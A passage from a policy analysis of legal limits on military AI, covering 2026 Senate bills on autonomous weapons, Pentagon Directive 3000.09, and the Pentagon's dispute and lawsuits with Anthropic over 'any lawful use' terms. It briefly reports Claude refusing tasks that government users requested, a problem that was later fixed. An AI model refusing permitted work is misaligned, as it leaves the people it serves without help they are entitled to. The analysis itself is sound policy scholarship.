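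The conditions made the anti-satellite bar and the 1992 test law easier to support, because a member of Congress could back either one without accepting that the United States should hold back regardless of what its rivals did. But a condition also lets another government end the limit, as India did. Congress could have named the countries whose tests counted, or required a new vote after a foreign test instead of ending the ban automatically.

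Most of these laws also restricted weapons that the armed forces could do without. Belgium had stopped making anti-personnel mines in 1990 and is not known to have used cluster munitions. When a Belgian parliamentary committee backed a ban on uranium ammunition in 2007, it removed the word "weapon" at the last minute so that the text would not cover American nuclear bombs on Belgian soil, according to the Campaign Against Depleted Uranium's *Belgium Bans Uranium Weapons & Armour*. The 1992 test law is the main exception, since American weapons designers valued testing highly, though Congress still allowed 15 more tests and paid to keep the test site ready.

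### Single-purpose weapons and general-purpose AI

Someone could object that all these laws covered single-purpose devices. Only armed forces need submunitions, so a ban deprives civilians of nothing they need, and no civilian industry keeps improving them. But AI companies keep improving their models for ordinary customers, and an army can buy the results, so a limit on military research would do little to slow that progress.

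The objection is strong against a research ban. A law against AI research that "could lead to" an autonomous weapon might cover almost any work on image recognition or planning. A test ban would also work poorly for AI, because engineers can test targeting software on recorded video or in a simulator, and no seismometer would detect the test. If a clause lifted an American limit when China tested a forbidden system, the two parties in Congress would argue over whether China had done so.

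The Belgian mine ban is a better precedent for AI because explosives and sensors are general-purpose technologies too. Quarries use explosives, and cars use proximity sensors. Belgium kept both legal but banned combining them so that a person's approach sets off the charge. A parliament could likewise leave AI models unrestricted but forbid the army to connect one to a weapon in a way that lets it choose and attack a person. The ban should cover storage as well as use, or the army might keep some of these weapons for emergencies. Enforcement would be harder than in Belgium, because inspectors can watch a mine being destroyed but can't be sure that nobody kept a copy of the software.

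Warner's 2003 rule could also work for AI, with changes. It allowed research but required a vote before engineering development. For a nuclear warhead, that stage typically costs hundreds of millions of dollars and is hard to hide in a budget. Adapting an existing model to guide a drone may cost very little, so Congress would do better to require the vote at a later, more visible step, such as buying the drones or approving the software for combat.

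The biggest difference between AI and the weapons these laws restricted is military demand. The Pentagon had no requirement for a new low-yield warhead in 2003, but it now wants tens of billions of dollars for drones and is giving AI a larger role in targeting. A general cap on military AI would therefore face much more resistance than most of these laws did. A ban on a narrow function that commanders think they can do without, perhaps targeting individuals by facial recognition, would be more likely to last.

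## The 2026 bills in Congress and how they would be enforced

In June 2026 several Democratic senators introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI, and the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee copied much of their language into its draft of the defense authorization act. The bills would mainly turn Pentagon policy into law. They would also forbid a few uses of AI, but only Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes close to capping what military AI systems can do.

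### What the Pentagon's directive already requires

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve each weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

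These officials check that commanders can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or request instructions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the reviews, as are supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive most of the process for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

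Congress has so far asked mainly for information. The authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The following year's act requires regular reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The Pentagon must also report waivers.

### The order to revise the directive

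In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated by September 3. The White House also told the Pentagon to review the new version every year. The revised directive has to fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllable as allowing people to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. But it never uses the phrase "human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep its old standard or drop it. Crowell & Moring warned that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

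No revised directive had become public by December 2, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV, that doctrine says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If the Pentagon has changed the directive, the defence committees should know by now, but they don't have to tell anyone else.

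### The Coons–Reed bill, step by step

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would add a new section to the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. Coons is the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, and Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee.

The bill's opening policy would require the Pentagon to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", under continuous and rigorous human oversight. Operators would need to be able to spot unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

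The bill then sorts weapons into two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails, while a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. Other AI capabilities have their own two levels, based on whether they use protected personal data and how badly a failure would harm the mission. Coons and Reed (2026) say in their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, that these levels scale human oversight to the risk. The bill doesn't do this for weapons, because it attaches no extra duty to Level 2. The only added duty is a privacy assessment for higher-risk AI capabilities.

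Each autonomous weapon would need a review before prototyping or formal development and another before fielding, much as it does under the directive. The main change is that both reviews would be decided by the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and has a strong interest in getting new technology to the troops. That under secretary would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy, who takes part in both reviews today, would have no required role.

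A successful review would be valid for three years, and weapons approved under the old directive would need a new review. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would also count as approved, but the bill doesn't define the term. A manufacturer might describe a drone with new targeting software as a variant because it has the same wings, motor and warhead.

Ten exceptions follow, which fall into these groups:

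- Supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, or that protect deployed drones, if they target equipment and not people.
- Cyber tools that officials reasonably judge to be non-lethal, unarmed vehicles, and systems that are not weapons.
- Unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance.
- Any weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if the Secretary of Defense finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects.

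The exception for systems that are "not weapon systems" could be very large, because a program that runs on a server at headquarters and selects targets is arguably not a weapon. Another part of the bill requires review of AI capabilities, and Pentagon lawyers could choose whichever of the two conflicting provisions is more convenient. Excepted systems would also be exempt from the bill's rules on operational testing, which apply only to systems under the general policy.

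Finally, the bill prohibits three uses of AI, even for the exempt weapons. The Secretary may not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, to track or target people in the United States without a warrant (with some exceptions for otherwise lawful activities), or to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

All three are limits on use, and the ban on lethal force is hard to apply. The bill defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" as Level 1 and Level 2, which describe how dangerous a weapon is. Because the definition doesn't specify what a person has to decide, when, or with what information, a judge couldn't use it to determine whether a lieutenant had exercised enough judgment.

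### One drone under the Coons–Reed rules

Suppose the army wants a loitering drone, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one can fly for 40 minutes, search a ten-kilometre square and attack armoured vehicles on its own if jamming cuts its radio link.

The drone is an autonomous weapon system because it can select and attack a target without further input. It doesn't qualify for the defensive exceptions because it is designed to hunt vehicles, not intercept an attack. It belongs in Level 2 because a recognition error could kill a busload of civilians.

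Before building a prototype, the army would have to show the under secretary that the drone's attack would stay within its 40-minute limit and its assigned square. It would also need a plan for realistic testing, protection against hackers, a design that accounts for the risk to bystanders, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding the drone, it would have to show that operators can use it lawfully, complete an updated legal review, and set up a way to detect when conditions change.

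The bill also requires personnel to "consistently monitor" a deployed autonomous weapon and to have a way to deactivate it. They can do neither once the enemy has jammed the radio link. The army might argue that a few minutes without contact still counts as consistent monitoring. It could also make the drone break off its attack when it loses contact, but it would then give up the ability it wanted most, which is to continue an attack despite jamming.

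Otherwise it could ask for the exception for unmonitored weapons. The Secretary would have to find the drone safer and more reliable for this job than a supervised drone that has already passed review. Reliability would be easy to argue where jamming is heavy, because a supervised drone might not work at all, but safety would be harder to argue. If the committees raised no objection within 30 days, the drone would be exempt from the bill's review and testing rules.

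The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply. But the officer who launched the drone could say that she exercised her judgment when she chose the square, the time and the type of target. This is a reasonable reading of the current standard, and nothing in the bill clearly rules it out. The drone would probably be fielded with every ability its designers gave it, after more paperwork and better testing than it might otherwise have had.

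### The competing bills

Senator Mark Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which uses a different standard, "ultimate human responsibility". The bill defines this as a person's ability to understand the situation in which a weapon operates, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law.

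Kelly's bill would put a stronger check on the loitering drone. The Pentagon couldn't field a weapon able to choose and attack targets without supervision until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic weapons tests, had certified it. A separate team would first try to jam, deceive or manipulate it. The director would also have to ensure it was retested after any significant software update, a requirement that addresses the new-software problem much better than the Coons–Reed rule on variants.

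But Kelly's design rules would require weapons to let operators supervise and stop an attack only "when appropriate given system design", and only as far as practicable. An engineer could therefore design a drone to fly without a radio link and argue that supervision isn't appropriate for that design. The bill would also allow autonomous interception of incoming threats where human supervision remains part of the design.

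Gillibrand's bill goes further and would set a capability limit, barring the Pentagon from developing offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The loitering drone would probably be illegal at the design stage. The army could argue that the drone is defensive, since armies also use such drones to stop an advancing column, or it could add a supervised mode and argue that the drone is no longer fully autonomous. A ban on any weapon *able* to attack without supervision would address both arguments.

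The bill, introduced on June 2, would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, according to Liang. The Coons–Reed bill forbids only the use of AI to decide to launch them, so an AI system could still pick the targets and recommend a strike if a person made the decision to launch.

Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate proposals. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Liang finds that the proposals from other Democratic senators contain more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the committee's text.

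The Senate committee largely followed Coons and Reed, and added substantial parts of Kelly's bill. Its draft would write the directive's review process into law, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. It would forbid AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting. The committee approved the whole defence bill 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

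Section 1524 of the House bill takes a lighter approach, as it would shape the revised directive but leave it as departmental policy. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme to record AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development through operation. The House committee also wanted a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

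| Proposal | Main rule for autonomous weapons | Does it cap capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Coons–Reed | Reviews before development and fielding | No |
| Kelly–Subramanyam | The test director must certify unsupervised weapons before fielding | No, but a weapon that fails certification stays out of service |
| Gillibrand | No development of offensive, fully autonomous weapons | Yes, for that class |
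| Senate committee | Coons–Reed reviews, with many of Kelly's safeguards | No |
| House | Instructions for revising the directive | No |

None of these proposals limits training compute, test scores or the number of drones that can act as a group, so a weapon that passes its reviews can be as capable as engineers can make it.

### Would the bills change anything?

The bills arguably ban little. The most important standard in the Senate committee's text comes from the directive, which has never clearly defined it. According to Small Wars Journal, Kelly's provision in the committee's draft writes the 2023 policy into law.

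Coons and Reed argue that China and Russia are adopting military AI quickly, that the United States has to keep up, and that good oversight will let commanders use it with more confidence. They did not set out to cap the technology. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed the draft's reviews, privacy assessments and incident repository on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates tighter rules.

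When Bloomberg News asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was not discussing the bills, but the same answer could be used to argue that they are unnecessary. The official presumably meant newer AI, since the Phalanx guns on navy ships have long been able to track and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves.

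If the Pentagon's claim is true, a statute would impose little new burden on it today. It would matter more if a later secretary wanted to drop the reviews. A secretary can do that now by signing a new directive, but under the Coons–Reed bill he would need another Act of Congress. This seems to be the best reason to pass the bill. The Pentagon could still change what the bill's legal reviews involve without asking Congress, because the bill ties them to several departmental directives "or successor" ones.

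### One committee's power to object

The Coons–Reed bill gives Congress a say over individual weapons only through its exemption for unmonitored weapons. The Secretary must notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber, and the exemption fails if any one of the four committees objects within 30 days.

This clause is probably unconstitutional under *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration law allowed the attorney general to let a deportable person stay in the country, but either chamber of Congress could overrule him. The attorney general let Jagdish Chadha stay, but the House voted to deport him. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change someone's legal rights and duties only by passing a law through both chambers and presenting it to the President. That rule also prevents a single committee from overruling an official.

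Supporters could argue that the committees' silence is a condition of the exemption, so an objection from one of them would mean only that the Secretary had not met that condition. A court would be unlikely to accept this argument, because the objection would still make the Secretary's otherwise lawful decision unlawful without a vote in either chamber or a chance for the President to veto the objection.

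If a court struck down the clause, the result could be worse than if Congress had never included it. In Chadha's case, the Court removed the House's veto and left the attorney general's power in place. If a court did the same here, the Secretary could exempt an unmonitored weapon after giving notice and waiting 30 days, even if the committees objected. A judge might instead cancel the whole exception, on the ground that Congress would never have granted it without the power to object. That would be better for anyone who wants supervised weapons, but Congress shouldn't rely on a court to choose that outcome.

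Congress has kept writing such clauses since 1983, and departments often respect them because the committees control their next budget. The Pentagon routinely asks the committees before it moves large sums between accounts. A Secretary who expected to leave office soon might care less about the next budget. The drafters could fix the problem by allowing an exemption only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the President.

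### Testers, waivers and secret programmes

The Coons–Reed and Kelly bills rely heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds. The Coons–Reed bill gives the director a dozen duties for every system it covers, including checking for unexpected behaviour, testing cyber defences and examining later software changes. A small office with hundreds of systems to check would probably have to rely on tests others had run.

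The Senate committee's draft would also authorize a new command for drones and robots. Section 917 would give the command its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review. The armed services already test their own weapons, but this command would exist to get drones into service, and it would also produce much of the evidence about whether they work. Vincent reports that Pentagon officials want their own planned version of the command to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027.

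Reviewers also face pressure to approve weapons quickly. In a memo on September 28, 2026, Hegseth told the department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Officials who reject a commander's request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. There is a good case for speed when drones are attacking troops. The memo doesn't change the rules on using these weapons, and the Coons–Reed bill would exempt many of them. But the bill sets no minimum time for the reviews it requires, so a future secretary could impose the same deadline on reviews of weapons that target people.

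Under the Coons–Reed waiver, the under secretary could "temporarily" waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year" in response to a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The drafters may have meant to limit waivers to one year, but the clause sets no maximum. The waiver would also be available in wartime, when the army would be most likely to field the loitering drone.

Secrecy weakens the reporting rules further. Congress normally receives notice of the Pentagon's most secret programmes, called special access programmes. For the most sensitive of these, the Secretary can give details only to the chair and senior opposition member of each defence committee, eight people in all. They can't discuss the programme publicly or ask most outside experts what its software can do. Gillibrand's ban would also apply to secret drones, but those eight people might be the only ones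 outside the executive branch able to notice a violation.

### Who could take the Pentagon to court

Neither the Coons–Reed bill nor Kelly's creates a new right to sue, a criminal offence or a funding bar. A soldier or foreign civilian who sued would face the obstacles that generally keep military disputes out of court. The domestic surveillance ban might be somewhat easier to enforce because it protects people in the United States, but they would still have to show that the military had actually tracked them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists couldn't sue over surveillance they had good reason to fear but couldn't prove.

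Company insiders may have the best chance of enforcing a limit in court. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a contractor that lied to the government to get paid, and can keep part of any money the court awards. If a contract required a drone to stop when it lost contact, and the manufacturer knowingly hid that it wouldn't, an engineer at the company could bring a case. The Act would not help if the Pentagon had knowingly accepted the drone as it was.

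A funding bar would put more pressure on officials. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials can lose their jobs for spending money that Congress has not made available, and doing so knowingly is a crime, although apparently no one has ever been convicted of it. Congress can apply milder pressure by holding back travel money. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's version restricts officials' travel until they meet various objectives. Congress could do the same until the Pentagon hands over the revised directive.

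### How officials evaded the Boland Amendments

In the 1980s Congress tried to stop the Reagan administration from supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It passed a series of funding restrictions named after Representative Edward Boland.

The December 1982 version barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of" overthrowing that government. The administration kept funding the rebels and said its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching guerrillas in El Salvador. A ban on weapons "for the purpose of" killing without human approval would invite the same response, because officials could say they had built a drone for some other purpose.

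In October 1984 Congress banned the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from directly or indirectly supporting the Contras' military operations. Staff of the National Security Council, the President's advisers on foreign policy and defence, took over supporting the Contras. They raised money from Saudi Arabia and private donors, and later used profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Some officials argued that the law didn't apply to the council because it was not an intelligence agency.

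The 2026 bills have a similar gap. They bind only the Department of Defense, so the CIA could buy the loitering drone with its own money, an ally could develop the forbidden software, or a contractor could operate drones that the Pentagon doesn't own. Congress could name every federal agency and ban indirect support, but the 1984 law was broad too, and determined officials still found an argument against it.

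The secret came out in late 1986. Nicaraguan troops shot down a supply plane and captured an American crew member, and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. Congress held long hearings. Prosecutors mostly charged officials with lying, obstruction and similar offences, because the amendments carried no criminal penalty. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of the two best-known defendants, Oliver North and John Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in 1992.

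The amendments made the Contras' supplies less reliable, and the scandal badly damaged the administration. But Congress learned about the breach roughly two years after passing the 1984 ban, and largely by luck. A forbidden change to a drone's software would be easier to hide than a supply plane. Kelly's requirement to keep records of target selection would help investigators, provided that officials couldn't delete the records first. His rule letting operators report concerns without fear of reprisal would also help.

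### Where the authorization act stands

The Senate committee's AI text can become law this year only if negotiators keep it in the authorization act. Staff from both chambers began comparing their bills in September. In mid-November the leaders of the two Armed Services committees planned to meet and produce a compromise within weeks, according to Legal 500, which expected no floor votes before December. No compromise text had appeared by December 2.

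The main disputes concern total spending and the war with Iran, not AI. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expects Congress to settle the act and the year's defence funding at the same time. Legal 500 still thought the act would probably pass, perhaps without many of the House's partisan provisions. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. Trump vetoed the act for fiscal year 2021, but Congress overrode the veto.

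The AI provisions have a reasonable chance of becoming law because Republicans on the Senate committee accepted them into the original draft and the House has its own version of the incident-reporting provision. Negotiators could easily keep the reviews and the repository while dropping the prohibitions. If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, all of these bills will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers and could consider Gillibrand's stricter ban, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

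## Limits that work through the companies supplying the AI

The 2026 bills would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI. Lawmakers could also limit military AI by restricting the companies that build it, because armed forces mostly buy their general-purpose models from private developers.

### From a company's model to a military system

A developer trains a model and may then make a version for government customers. Anthropic, for example, has supplied Claude Gov through partners' platforms since March 2025. A defence contractor can build such a model into a larger product, such as a program that proposes targets.

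According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before using it. Once they have installed it, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it. To update the model, the company has to train a replacement.

A legislature could regulate any of these steps. A limit on training would affect every customer, civilian or military. Lawmakers could instead require a licence to sell models to armed forces, set the terms of the contract, or forbid the defence ministry to install a replacement model until independent examiners have tested it. A rule on updates would not stop the military from using the model it already has, which would keep working without them.

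Rules on selling AI models are weak when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used one to build a military tool. National borders also limit what a state can control. The British Parliament, for example, can forbid its own forces to buy a Californian model but has little say over how the company trains it.

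### The order to accept "any lawful use"

Companies can also set limits themselves. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were on how the AI could be used, and the court found that they existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon accepted them in July 2025, when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

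That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would remain until Congress changed the law. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, given the harm a mistake could cause. A better model could overcome that objection.

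The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not control how the military uses AI. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said the company's leaders had told him that officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that controls lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

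This objection is serious if officers would need a company's permission during a fight, but weaker if the restriction is fixed and both sides know it in advance, because the Pentagon can then plan around it or buy from someone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

### The government's measures against Anthropic

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and exclude it from defence work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry to meet defence needs, to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential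 to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

The formal decisions followed on March 3, under two procurement laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. Other agencies, including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also cut off access. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

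Negotiations hadn't actually ended. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei with revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one against each designation. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

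The final rulings also went in opposite directions, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the label a punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from the refusal of a contract term |
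| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, September 25 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving the company no hearing beforehand. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage by an adversary, and that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

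The law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent. The majority disagreed, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and held that a company manipulates a model by training it not to perform certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

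Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

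On retaliation, Lin's account fits the evidence better. Michael's memo justifying the label listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The failed contract talks explain why the Pentagon wanted a different supplier, but not why it needed a security designation to get one. The majority had a stronger case on trained-in refusals. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. The best-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

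On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

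Even if Anthropic wins, Claude might not return to military systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers. If the ruling stands, suppliers will have a reason not to train limits into their models. Congress could remove that deterrent by amending the 2018 law to exempt restrictions that companies disclose before a sale.

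### When the law is the main limit

An "any lawful use" clause lets the military use a model for anything the law does not forbid, even if the supplier's own policy would prohibit it. The main limits are then statutes, the Constitution and the laws of war. American statutes contain very little on autonomous weapons, so a commander could use a language model to choose and attack targets without supervision, as long as the attacks obeyed the laws of war.

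Directive 3000.09 doesn't fill the gap, because if it were revised to permit a use, that use would immediately become lawful under the contract. Government lawyers would also decide what counts as lawful, and a supplier that can't see the military's prompts would rarely know enough to disagree.

OpenAI's contracts raise the same problem. The company says they prohibit using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That sounds like the restriction the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. But the contract language OpenAI published in early 2026 applied the ban where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If that wording still applies, the Pentagon can narrow the ban by changing its policy.

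The clause has a good democratic argument behind it. Voters did not elect Amodei, and companies change their policies. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025. A legislature could tighten every "any lawful use" contract by passing one statute, without renegotiating any of them. But this argument assumes that the legislature will act. Several senators introduced bills in response to the dispute, but until Congress passes one, the clause removes the limits set by companies without replacing them with legal ones.

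### Military exclusions in general AI laws

Laws on civilian AI do little to fill this gap because most exclude the armed forces. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

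Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to a system that a company sells to both hospitals and an army. The exclusion also refers to AI *systems*, while the Act has separate duties for the general-purpose *models* inside them. A developer that offers a large model on the European market therefore has to assess its risks even if a defence ministry is among the customers. But a company could make a separate version for armed forces alone, much as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and a targeting system built on that version would be outside the Act.

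The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The organisation's founding statute excludes defence in nearly the same words, so its members could hardly have agreed to cover it in the convention. The convention also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

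American state laws have similar gaps. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so developers need not plan for disasters that the military lawfully causes with their models. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, exempted work under Defense Department contracts unless the system influenced decisions about jobs or housing. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

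A U.S. state could not cap the military's AI, because the Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government directly or singling out its contractors for worse treatment. States can apply general rules to developers in their territory, but a state cap on training would affect the Pentagon only because it buys from those developers.

### Could a legislature cap private development?

Congress probably has the power to forbid private companies from training models above a set level. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce between the states, and the Supreme Court reads that power broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market. Congress's authority is much clearer over a developer that buys chips from one state, rents computers in another and sells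 to customers in all fifty.

Nuclear energy is the closest precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a near-monopoly on fissile material and the plants that made it. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors, but only with a licence.

The free-speech objection is stronger. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as expression, and a developer could argue that training a model and the answers it produces are expression too. If judges agreed, they might treat a licence requirement for training as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts very rarely allow such rules. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model is speech.

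Courts would almost certainly strike down a law against models that express certain opinions. A compute cap applies whatever the model says, so judges would probably review it less strictly and ask whether it serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied that test to a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and upheld the law on national security grounds. Developers could still argue that a cap set at a fixed number of FLOP would block many harmless models.

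Owners could also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying. A ban on future training would leave companies with chips and data centres they could use for other work, so a claim would be hard to win. In 1942 the government closed gold mines to free miners for war work, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the government owed the owners nothing. An order to hand over an existing model would be much more like a taking.

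Other democracies have fewer constitutional obstacles, and Britain has hardly any. In the EU, a cap would have to be proportionate, because the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business. The AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market, but this power applies to individual models on sale and does not stop a company from training a bigger one.

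### Proposals to halt or license the most advanced models

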